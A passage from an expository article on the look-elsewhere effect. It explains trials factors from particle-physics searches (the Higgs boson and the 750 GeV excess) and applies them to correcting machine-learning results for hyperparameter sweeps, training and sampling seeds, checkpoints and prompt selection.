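Unlike Davies's bound, the exponential formula never gives a value above 1. The difference matters for weak results. At 2 sigma in the Gross–Vitells example, the bound on the global p-value is 0.80, but the formula gives 0.55 from the same total.

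In Grosso and colleagues' example, the Bayer–Seljak factor averaged 52, close to the 50 from direct simulation. It varied by about 20% between datasets because it depends on the width of one observed peak. The method assumes this width is typical of the whole range, so it is less suitable when the measurement error changes greatly with mass.

### Using the rest of the curve

Other methods use more of the observed data. Davies showed in 1987 that the total distance the curve of Z travels up and down, V, is enough to estimate the number of upcrossings. Each upward stretch crosses every level it passes through, so the number of upcrossings added up over all levels is about V/2. Combining this with the known e^(−Z²/2) shape gives:

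global p ≈ local p + V × e^(−Z²/2) / √(8π)

Bayer, Seljak and Robnik (2021), in *Self-Calibrating the Look-Elsewhere Effect*, use the heights of the lower peaks instead. Suppose the highest peak in a scan is at 5 sigma and the second highest is at 3 sigma. Two peaks reach 3 sigma, so two is a rough estimate of the expected number at that level. Multiplying two by e^(−(25 − 9)/2) gives a global p-value of about 0.0007. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single lower peak, and including more improves it. If some of the lower peaks are real signals, the p-value will be too high, so the method is conservative.

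### Simulating the curve directly

Ananiev and Read treat the curve as a Gaussian process instead of using Davies's bound. A Gaussian process is a random curve whose heights at any set of masses follow a joint normal distribution. Once they know the correlation between the heights at every pair of masses, they can draw random curves from this distribution and record each one's maximum, without simulating or fitting any more data.

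They get the correlations from a small set of artificial datasets. Each one contains exactly the expected background, except for an upward fluctuation of one standard error in a single bin of the histogram. Fitting these datasets shows how a fluctuation in each bin affects Z at every mass, and adding up the effects gives the correlations. The model from the Gross–Vitells example needed 155 datasets, one for each bin.

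In another example with 61 bins, 1,000 ordinary simulations took nine and a half minutes on a laptop, while estimating the correlations took 23 seconds and drawing ten million random curves took another 27. The trials factors from the random curves agreed closely with those from ordinary simulations, including at low significance, where Davies's bound is too high. In the Gross–Vitells example, the two methods diverged only at very high significance. Ananiev and Read attribute this divergence to event counts that don't quite follow a normal distribution.

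### The Higgs boson and the 750 GeV bump

In 2012, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. *Observation of a new particle* (2012) reports the result from one of them, ATLAS, which searched masses from 110 to 600 GeV and found an excess near 126 GeV with a local significance of 5.9 sigma. The local p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the global p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ (5.1 sigma), so the trials factor was about 100. Zhang, Ding and colleagues give a factor of 20 to 30 for the Higgs searches, which is inconsistent with these p-values.

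ATLAS also calculated a global significance of 5.3 sigma for the range from 110 to 150 GeV, roughly the masses that earlier evidence had not ruled out. That significance implies a trials factor of about 34. The range was twelve times narrower, but the trials factor fell by only about two-thirds, probably because the most precise measurements were concentrated at low masses. The search for decays into two photons, for example, covered only 110 to 150 GeV.

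A factor of 100 reduced the significance of the Higgs result by only 0.8 sigma, because the tail of the normal distribution falls very steeply that far from the mean. Weaker results lose more significance. If the excess had been 3 sigma, the factor would have been about 50 and the global significance only about 1.5 sigma.

A weaker excess appeared in 2015, when ATLAS found more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV. The local significance was 3.9 sigma, but the global significance was only 2.1 sigma, which implies a trials factor of roughly 370. The search covered a range of widths as well as masses, and Grosso and colleagues note that ATLAS used simulations over both and checked the result with the Euler characteristic method. CMS, the other large team, saw a smaller excess at a similar mass, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers proposing explanations. In August 2016,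 with several times more data, both teams reported that the excess had disappeared.

A global significance of 2.1 sigma means that about one in 55 searches with no real signal would produce an excess this strong. The collider's teams run many searches, so they should expect some results like this.

### Why physicists require 5 sigma

The 5-sigma rule predates these methods. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for it to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to explain why so many reported particles had not reappeared. Physicists at the time looked for bumps by eye in histograms from many experiments, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year.

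The chance of an upward fluctuation of at least 4 sigma is about 1 in 32,000, so 100,000 potential bumps should include about three that large by chance, and about 135 of at least 3 sigma. At 5 sigma, a false bump should appear only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma before trying to explain a result, and told experimenters to repeat the experiment if the result was weaker.

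Rosenfeld also warned that choices made after looking at the data could turn a fluctuation of 2 or 3 sigma into an apparent 4 or 5. A program called GAME let physicists test their judgement by hiding a real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no bumps. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the real one.

Rosenfeld's count covered a whole field because nobody could yet calculate a trials factor for an individual search. Physicists now can, but they still usually apply the 5-sigma threshold to the local significance. With a trials factor of several hundred, a result that just reaches 5 sigma locally has a global significance of only 3 to 4 sigma. Grosso and colleagues recommend applying the threshold to the global significance instead. The trials factor would then account for the trials within each search, and the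 strict threshold would leave a margin for other, uncounted searches.

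## Does the physics method work for learning rates and other continuous settings?

A learning rate, like the mass of an undiscovered particle, can take any value in a range, and two nearby learning rates often produce models that miss many of the same items. If a run's score changes smoothly with the learning rate, Davies's bound gives a trials factor that stays the same however many learning rates the developer tries. But the score often doesn't change smoothly, and a developer with an ordinary grid of runs rarely needs the bound. Applying the bound to tuning extrapolates from the physics results, and the worked numbers below come from the physicists' formulas, not from measurements of real sweeps.

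### From masses to settings

Each part of a particle search has a counterpart in a sweep.

| Particle search | Learning-rate sweep |
|---|---|
| Mass | Learning rate, on a logarithmic scale |
| Local significance Z at one mass | Paired difference from the baseline at one setting, divided by its standard error |
| Width of the template | Distance over which settings stop sharing errors |
| Simulated background | Item results with random signs, or centred and resampled |
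| Search range | Range of learning rates, fixed before the sweep |

Plotting the standardised difference against the learning rate gives a curve. If no setting is a real improvement, the developer makes a false claim when the curve's highest point passes the threshold.

The developer can imitate a background-only simulation by multiplying each item's row of paired differences by +1 or −1 at random and recalculating the whole curve. The developer can then apply the Gross and Vitells method unchanged, counting upcrossings at a low level and extrapolating, without any new training.

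The choice of scale doesn't affect the count, since stretching the horizontal axis moves the upcrossings without adding or removing any. A logarithmic scale is convenient because equal distances then represent equal ratios of learning rates, which are more likely than equal differences to have similar effects.

### Measuring the correlation length

For a smooth curve with normally distributed heights, the version of Davies's formula that Grosso and colleagues quote depends only on how quickly the correlation falls between close neighbours. Let c be the correlation between the paired differences of two settings a short distance d apart. For a smooth curve, c is approximately 1 − d²/(2ℓ²), where ℓ is the correlation length. Rearranging gives an estimate:

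ℓ ≈ d / √(2(1 − c))

If the correlation follows a bell curve and is 0.946 for two learning rates a tenth of a decade apart (a ratio of about 1.26), the correlation length is about 0.3 decades, or a factor of two in the learning rate. The correlation then falls to 0.61 at one correlation length and 0.14 at two.

In practice the correlation may never reach zero. All the differences use the same baseline, and some items are hard at every learning rate, so even settings at opposite ends of the range share errors. The formula still works because it uses only the drop in correlation between neighbouring settings. A developer who included distant pairs when fitting a bell curve would get the wrong correlation length.

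A single length may not describe the whole range either. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 image classifiers at each of several learning rates. A learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy and the least variation between runs. Doubling it to 1.0 raised the standard deviation of test accuracy from 0.148 to 0.168 points, and Jordan estimates the variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. If training is less stable at high learning rates, neighbouring settings there will probably share fewer errors.

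To allow for this, the developer can calculate √(2(1 − c)) for each pair of neighbouring settings and add the results. The total measures the range in correlation lengths, and less stable regions contribute more. With 31 learning rates spaced a tenth of a decade apart and a correlation of 0.946 at every step, the total is 9.9.

The settings must be close enough together to show the shape of the curve. The widest spacing that Ananiev and Read found safe is just under half a correlation length, as defined here. With a correlation length of 0.3 decades, that means more than 20 settings over three decades. Grosso and colleagues came within 5% of the dense-grid result at a wider spacing, equivalent to about 15 settings over the same range. A typical sweep of six or seven learning rates is too coarse by either standard.

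### A learning rate searched over three decades

Suppose a developer searches learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, a range of three decades, and the correlation length is 0.3 decades. The range then covers ten correlation lengths, and Davies's bound becomes:

global p ≤ local p + (10 / 2π) × e^(−Z²/2)

| Local significance | Local p-value | Bound on global p-value | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|
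| 2 sigma | 0.023 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 3 sigma | 0.0013 | 0.019 | 14 |
| 4 sigma | 0.000032 | 0.00057 | 18 |

These factors apply whether we try 30, 300 or 3,000 learning rates. Halving the correlation length would nearly double them, so an error in estimating that length matters more than the number of runs.

In the running example, where a paired difference has a standard error of 0.92 points, the best learning rate must beat the baseline by about 2.4 points to be significant at the 5% global level. Bonferroni's correction for 301 learning rates would require 3.3 points.

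### Adding more parameters

Suppose the developer also searches a second parameter, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and its range also covers ten correlation lengths. The curve becomes a surface, and the Vitells and Gross formula replaces Davies's bound. For this example it is:

global p ≈ local p + e^(−Z²/2) × (3.18 + 6.35 × Z)

The factor at 4 sigma rises from 18 to about 300. The general formula gains a term with each added parameter, which gives the following results.

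| Parameters, each covering ten correlation lengths | Trials factor at 4 sigma | Required lead at a 5% global level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 300 | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 4,900 | 3.9 points |

Each new parameter multiplies the factor by about 16. Most of this comes from a tenfold increase in the number of separate regions, and the rest from being able to adjust one more setting within each region. The required lead rises much more slowly.

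A parameter's effect on the factor depends on how much it changes the item results. If the second parameter's whole range covered only a tenth of a correlation length, the factor would rise from 18 to just 21. Searching ten parameters, eight of which have almost no effect, is therefore close to searching two.

Measuring the correlation length over a full two-dimensional grid would take hundreds of runs. Vitells and Gross describe a possible shortcut for problems with a symmetry. Their simulated background was uniform around the sky, so they divided it into 18 identical slices and simulated only one. Forty simulations of that slice gave constants of 28 and 120 for the whole sky, consistent with the 33 and 123 from full maps. A developer could similarly vary one parameter at a time in small steps, with about 20 runs per parameter. But this assumes that the correlation length for the learning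 rate is the same at every weight decay. It also misses trade-offs between the parameters, because if raising one has nearly the same effect on the items as raising the other, the surface has fewer independent regions than the two lengths imply.

### Fixed grids and moving optimisers

The trials factor of a fixed grid can't exceed the number of runs, which is the factor Bonferroni uses. When the curve is smooth, the continuous figure, 14 at 3 sigma, is also an upper limit, so the developer can use whichever is smaller. That is 7 for a grid of seven learning rates chosen in advance, and 14 for a grid of 31. A developer with stored marks can do better still with the maximum-statistic test.

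The continuous count is more useful before the sweep, when a developer is deciding how wide a range to search and how many evaluation items to buy. It also helps with p-values too small to estimate with a practical number of resamples.

Unlike the maximum-statistic test, Davies's bound can also correct for a search by an optimiser, a program that chooses each new setting based on the scores so far. The bound limits the highest point of the whole curve, and the optimiser's result can't be above that point, so the bound holds for any path through the range. Grosso and colleagues compare this to post-selection inference, a group of statistical methods that remain valid whichever model the analyst selects.

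In this example, the protection means that an optimiser that tries 60 combinations of two parameters needs a factor of about 180 at 3 sigma, which is three times the number of runs.

The developer must also fix the search range before starting. Suppose the best learning rate is at one edge of the three decades, and the developer extends the search by another decade. If they would have done the same at the other edge, the relevant range is five decades, and the factor at 3 sigma is 23 instead of 14. A developer who would keep extending the range until the score stopped improving has no fixed range to put into the formula.

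### When the curve is jagged

Counting upcrossings assumes that settings that are close enough together give almost identical item results. A new random seed for each run breaks this assumption, because even two runs with the same learning rate then differ. The curve jumps at every setting, so the number of upcrossings grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

Keeping the seed fixed may not make the curve smooth. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one bit in a network's starting weights and nothing else. The final models varied about as much as with any other source of randomness, in both image classification and language modelling. Jordan reproduced the effect but found that it depends on training length. A slightly different learning rate changes nearly every weight from the first update, so it should have at least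 as much effect as changing one bit.

The physics method is more promising for fine-tuning. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both with the same data order and other randomness. When they changed a single weight at the start of training from scratch, the copies reliably reached different solutions. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pre-training.

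Kwok and colleagues mainly tested whether the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because two networks can show no such rise and still get different items right.

Marking answers as right or wrong causes a further problem, even if training is perfectly smooth. As the learning rate rises, each item switches between right and wrong at particular values. Halving the distance between two learning rates roughly halves the number of items that switch between them, but on a smooth curve it would cut the number to a quarter. The accuracy curve therefore has small jumps at every scale.

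To detect these problems, the developer can halve the spacing between settings and recalculate the total of √(2(1 − c)).

| Reason that neighbouring results differ | Change in the total when the spacing is halved |
|---|---|
| Item scores change gradually | Almost none |
| Items switch between right and wrong | Rises by a factor of about 1.4 |
| Every run has a new seed | Roughly doubles |

If the total keeps rising, the range has no correlation length of the kind Davies's formula needs. The total at one spacing may still roughly describe that grid, but it doesn't apply to an optimiser that can try values between the grid points.

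A graded score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, would remove the jumps caused by marking answers right or wrong. But the resulting correction would apply only to that score, so a developer who selects and reports on accuracy can't use it to correct the accuracy result. For a fixed grid, the maximum-statistic test avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about settings between the ones tested.

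The heights of the curve must also be close to normally distributed. This assumption is usually reasonable for an average over hundreds of right-or-wrong differences, but less so when runs rarely disagree with the baseline. A run that differs from the baseline on only ten items can't score more than 3.2 standard errors above it under sign flipping, so extrapolating the formula to 4 standard errors is meaningless for that run.

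### A similar model in hyperparameter research

*Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) models a sweep in much the same way, but for a different purpose. It treats the measured error at each setting as the true error plus noise that follows a Gaussian process. A constant κ describes how quickly the correlation between settings can fall and corresponds to 1/(2ℓ²).

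Nagler and colleagues' main theorem bounds the expected regret, which is how much worse, on average, the selected setting truly is than the best available one. When every setting uses the same split into training and validation data, the part of the bound that represents bad luck depends on κ and not on the number of settings tried. This agrees with the physics result that a finer grid eventually stops increasing the effective number of comparisons. The theorem doesn't give a p-value, and Nagler and colleagues warn that its numerical constants come from a worst-case analysis and have little practical meaning.

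Their model avoids the jumps caused by right-or-wrong marking because its correlations describe losses averaged over possible training sets. Averaging turns each mark into a probability, which can change gradually. A developer has only one trained model at each setting, so the real curve may be rougher than the averaged one.

Nagler and colleagues also examined giving each setting its own random split. If 20% of the data goes to validation each time, the correlation between any two settings' scores falls to a fifth of its previous value, so the search contains more independent comparisons. Even so, separate splits generally led to better choices in random searches over 500 settings on tabular data. With a fixed split, one unlucky sample can make a whole region of good settings look bad, and separate splits reduce that risk. A larger effective number of comparisons inflates the winner's score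 more but doesn't necessarily make the selected system worse.

The theory's limits also apply to the physics method. It covers a finite set of settings chosen in advance and mostly leaves out optimisers that use earlier scores to choose the next settings. Its normal approximation typically fails for very sensitive measures such as log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the experiments, separate splits rarely helped with log-loss.

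### Flexible models and mixed searches

Grosso and colleagues discuss a harder version of the problem in physics, where researchers now train flexible machine-learning models on the same data they are testing. A classical template can match only fluctuations of one shape, but a neural network can fit fluctuations of any shape, anywhere in the data. The network's resolution, the finest detail it can pick up, takes the place of the template's width. This resolution depends on the architecture, the regularisation (limits on the model's complexity) and the course of training. Physicists usually can't set it directly or even determine it, so they can't divide a search range by a known width.

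The Gross–Vitells extrapolation also fails, because the test statistic from such a model generally doesn't follow the distribution that the extrapolation assumes. Physicists can repeat the whole analysis on background-only data, but at 5 sigma this would mean retraining the model about ten million times. They can instead train on one part of the data and test on another, though this reduces sensitivity somewhat. Grosso and colleagues consider faster calibration one of the most important open problems in the area.

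An ordinary tuning sweep is easier to correct because the developer trains the models on data separate from the evaluation items, so those items affect only which run wins. Grosso and colleagues treat models with different hyperparameters, applied to the same data, as multiple correlated tests. They recommend running all of them on the same background-only datasets and reporting one global p-value. Flipping the signs of whole rows does the equivalent for a sweep without retraining. If the evaluation items leak into the training data, however, the developer has the same harder problem as the physicists.

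Many sweeps also mix continuous parameters with choices that have no natural distance between them, such as the type of optimiser. Physicists face this mix when they search for long-lived particles, because they scan the mass continuously but test only a few lifetimes. Grosso and colleagues note that neither Davies's framework nor the standard multiple-testing corrections fully covers such searches, and they leave the problem open.

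A developer can still get a safe upper bound by adding the bounds for the separate searches. With three training optimisers and the earlier learning-rate range for each, the factor at 3 sigma is at most 3 × 14 = 42. If the three searches share errors, the true factor could be as low as about 14.

The same addition works for conditional parameters, which exist only under some choices of other settings. If one optimiser has only a learning rate and another also has a momentum setting covering ten correlation lengths, the limits are 14 and about 180, which add up to roughly 200. With a fixed list of runs, the maximum-statistic test makes these sums unnecessary, whether the settings are continuous, categorical or conditional.

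## Do seeds, checkpoints and prompts each count as trials?

The maximum-statistic test treats every run alike, whether it differs from the others in its learning rate, seed, checkpoint or prompt. Each of these choices is a trial in one sense, because every extra run is another chance to get the top score through luck on the evaluation items. But one seed may also produce a truly better model than another, and whether that advantage counts as ability or luck depends on what the developer claims.

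### Configuration, seed and item variance

When all the runs use the same items, the variance of their scores has three parts:

variance of scores = configuration variance + seed variance + item variance

The configuration part reflects real differences between settings, averaged over seeds. The seed part reflects real differences between models trained with the same settings. The item part is luck from the particular questions used, excluding luck common to all runs.

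| Claim | Real parts of the winner's lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model is accurate | Configuration, seed | Items |
| This configuration trains accurate models | Configuration | Seed, items |
| This method works well at typical settings | None | Configuration, seed, items |

Suppose a developer trains one configuration with ten seeds. The models' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and item luck adds a spread of 0.65 points, as in the 200-run example. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.65²), or 1.19 points. The best of the ten should score about 71.8% and have a true accuracy of about 71.3%. If the developer deploys that model, its score overstates its accuracy by 0.5 points. Reporting 71.8% as the accuracy of the configuration overstates it by 1.8 points.

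Adding evaluation items shrinks the first error towards zero but leaves most of the second. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as an old one, and a developer compares the best of ten seeds of the new method with a single seed of the old. All 11 models are equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins 10 times in 11, however many items the evaluation set has. Resampling the items doesn't help, because it keeps the trained models fixed. The developer needs to train several seeds of both methods and compare either their averages or the best of an equal number from each.

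If the claim is about a procedure that includes picking the best of ten seeds, the real part of the chosen seed's advantage counts too, because anyone who repeats the procedure will get a similar advantage on average.

### Are lucky training seeds really better?

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and concluded that the seed alone could explain a difference of half a point in accuracy, even without an unusually good or bad seed.

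In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared seeds with other sources of variation on five tasks: classifying images, dividing images into regions, two language tasks, and predicting how peptides bind to an immune-system protein. For each source, they trained 200 models, varying only that source at random. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples.

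Bouthillier and colleagues also ran each of several hyperparameter search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per run. Repeating the search caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights, so a researcher who varies only the starting weights misses much of the uncertainty about a method's performance. The total variation was about as large as the typical gap between successive published records. The sources of variation interact, so their separate variances don't add up to the total, and the three-part formula above is only an approximation.

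These experiments measured how much test scores vary, not how much the models' true accuracies vary. To separate the two, Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds passed 95%. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of seeds that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half came from luck with those particular test images.

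The true variance between seeds can be estimated from stored marks:

true seed variance ≈ variance of scores across seeds − (1/n²) × Σ (variance of the marks on each item across seeds)

The subtracted term is the variance the scores would have if each model's mistakes on different items were unrelated. A truly better seed raises the chance of success on many items at once, which adds variance beyond that amount. The table shows Jordan's estimates, in points. The last two columns apply them to the best of ten seeds, assuming normal distributions.

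| Training | Standard deviation of scores | True standard deviation | Lead of the best of ten | Real part of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Trying ten seeds is worthwhile for BERT-large, an older language model known for unstable fine-tuning, but nearly useless for the fully trained image classifier. Results also vary more between seeds when the test data don't resemble the training data. For models trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

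A developer with only ten seeds can use the same formula, but the result will be rough. The standard error of a variance estimated from ten scores is almost half the variance, so the developer could not detect a small difference in true quality.

For current language models, the answer seems to depend on how the model is trained and on the benchmark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed when fine-tuning a model, and removed randomness from its answers by always taking the most likely next token. The variation between trained models was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Luck with the test questions alone shouldn't produce that much variation, so some seeds probably did train better models. When Wang compared pairs of training seeds, significant differences were more common than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark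 and less common on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

Reinforcement learning can be especially variable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between training seeds, at which the best of ten would beat the method's average by 7.7 points. It calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures closely match the usual formula for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain:

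seeds per method = 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds / gain)²

The formula needs the standard deviation between independent training runs. The variation between prompts within one evaluation can't replace it.

### Luck in sampled answers

A sampling seed controls the random choices a trained model makes as it writes an answer. Unlike a lucky training seed, a sampling seed that happened to produce good answers from one model to one set of questions won't improve the answers to new questions. The part of a score that comes from sampling is therefore luck under every claim in the table above.

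A developer who evaluates the same model ten times and keeps the highest score has made ten comparisons that are independent except that they share the same test items. Averaging the ten scores takes the same amount of compute and removes most of the run-to-run luck that keeping the highest score selects for.

Stored marks also give a much better estimate of sampling noise than total scores do. The model draws its answer to each question separately, so the variance from sampling is just the term that Jordan's formula subtracts:

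sampling variance = (1/n²) × Σ (variance of the marks on each item across repeats)

In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the variance estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the formula's estimate. The formula doesn't give the whole variance between training seeds, because each training seed affects all of a model's answers.

Sampling noise is largest on small reasoning benchmarks. AIME'24 and AIME'25 each contain 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 problems. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten seeds on tests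 this small.

A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The expected best score from ten evaluations of this unchanged model is about 36%, which could be mistaken for a gain of more than 7 points from further training.

### Which reasoning gains survived?

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated several models that other researchers had trained from this same DeepSeek model using reinforcement learning. They averaged scores over ten sampling seeds on each AIME test and three on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The table shows how many points each model's score changed from the starting model's.

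| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues judged only DeepScaleR's gains to be robust across benchmarks. None of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than the starting model, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. STILL-3 also showed no significant improvement, and neither did Light-R1, which started from a larger DeepSeek model. FastCuRL and II-Thought improved modestly, but their gains on AIME'24 didn't carry over significantly to AIME'25.

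Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller gains on AIME'25 as overfitting to older benchmarks. That may be right, but the evidence from any one model is weak. FastCuRL's gain was 2.9 points smaller on AIME'25 than on the older test, and the standard error of that difference from sampling noise alone is about 2.9 points, even after averaging ten seeds.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, held up better. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, beat its comparison model by 18.2 points on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when applied to base models that had not already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. However, the gains on AIME'24 again mostly did not carry over to AIME'25.

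Averaging ten sampling seeds gives a fairer score for each released model, but each row of the table still represents only one trained model. DeepScaleR's result is good evidence that the released model improved, but weaker evidence that repeating the training with a new seed would produce the same gain.

Some later papers make this distinction explicitly. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports scores from four rounds of sampling and notes that they don't measure variation between training runs. Its new model scored 54.2% on AIME'24, against 50.8% for the stronger of the two models it was built from. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 8.0 points, so the 3.3-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points. On a larger mathematics test, the standard deviations were below 0.6 points.

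*TGRL* (2026) averaged over 16 answers per problem and repeated the evaluation with five seeds to measure the remaining noise. The standard deviation across seeds was typically between 1 and 4 points. The paper's method scored 3.0 to 6.9 points higher on AIME than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This is reasonable evidence of a lead for the particular models tested, but repeating the evaluation can't show how much that lead depends on the training seed.

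To support a claim about the method, the developer has to repeat the training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, varying the order and selection of the data. The new method beat the main alternative on six benchmarks with every seed, and its average improvement had a p-value of about 0.008. On AIME'24 and AMC'23, however, the standard deviations were as large as the gains.

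### Checkpoints along one training path

Saving 20 checkpoints from one training run adds 20 columns to the table of results, but they all come from one training seed. The checkpoints share their starting weights and most of their training. Late in training the learning rate is usually low, so the weights barely change between neighbouring checkpoints, and these checkpoints succeed and fail on nearly the same items. Early checkpoints are more distinct, but they are usually too weak to be selected.

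Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this variation for language models. Over the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had a range of 1.7 points. If the scores behaved like 30 normal draws, the best checkpoint would be about 0.85 points above the average. The test has 1,172 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best score from 30 independent models would be about 2.9 points too high. The 30 checkpoints therefore count as only about two independent runs under the expected-maximum definition. The number would be lower if some checkpoints were truly better than others.

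Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmark scores that varied more between final checkpoints also varied more between these models, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy without training more models. But the correlation doesn't mean that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between seeds, so 30 checkpoints can't replace 30 seeds.

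Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the mean of 30 benchmarks.

Neighbouring checkpoints are much closer to independent trials when the model samples its answers, because each evaluation adds new sampling noise. Wang compared two training runs started from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified. The noise from the choice of items was about a sixth of the noise from sampling. For models near 50% accuracy, Wang's rule of thumb for the total noise implies that sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest-scoring of 30 equally good checkpoints would then score about 3 points too high, even if their weights were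 almost identical. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

### Prompts have no natural distance

A developer can place learning rates on a scale and checkpoints along a training path, but prompts have no similar scale. Two prompts that differ by a single word may give almost identical results, or very different ones if that word specified the answer format. Davies's bound and other methods that need a correlation length therefore don't apply to prompts, so the developer has to measure how similar prompts are from their results on each test item.

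Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the 1,000 items, all with a true accuracy of 70%. If each pair of prompts differs in correctness on 20 items, their scores correlate at 0.95, and picking the highest-scoring prompt inflates its score by about 0.6 points. If each pair differs on 150 items, the correlation is 0.64 and the inflation is about 1.6 points. The maximum-statistic test works in both cases without requiring a judgement about how similar the prompts' wording is.

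*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much the measured effect of prompt wording depends on which prompts a developer considers. On a sample of MMLU questions, accuracy under four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because it often led to answers that were cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

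Differences between prompts also remain when the evaluation set grows. In a simplified version of Messing's model, with V prompts and N items, the variance of the average score is:

prompt variance / V + item variance / N + interaction variance / (N × V)

More items shrink the last two terms, but only more prompts shrink the first. A developer who picks the best of 20 prompts can therefore gain an advantage that adding items would not remove. This advantage is real if the developer ships the system with that prompt, but it is misleading if the claim is that one model is better than another across reasonable prompts, especially if the developer tuned the prompt for only one of them.

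### Prompts in embedding benchmarks

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied this problem for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or group it. Many of these models take a short instruction with the text, and the main benchmark for them, MTEB, uses one instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had three language models write alternative instructions, checked the results by hand, and removed near-duplicates. They then tested six embedding models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each.

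Most of the models had reported scores above the median across these prompts. We would expect this pattern if developers tried several prompts and published the best result, but it doesn't prove that they did. A default prompt may be better because somebody wrote it carefully or because similar wording appeared in the model's training data. Some reported scores were also too low. The default prompts for the BGE models put them near the bottom of the range on three datasets.

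The choice of prompt alone changed rankings. The largest BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first when it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. The second case is an upper limit on manipulation, since contributors to a public leaderboard control only their own prompts.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that trying a few prompts can improve performance by up to 10 points with almost no effort. A company that will use the winning prompt may benefit from most of such a gain. The study covers only English text and models with up to 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

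### "LLM hacking" in social science

Prompt choices can also affect research that uses language models as a tool. A social scientist might have a model label thousands of political texts by ideology, then test whether two parties differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one reached using reference labels.

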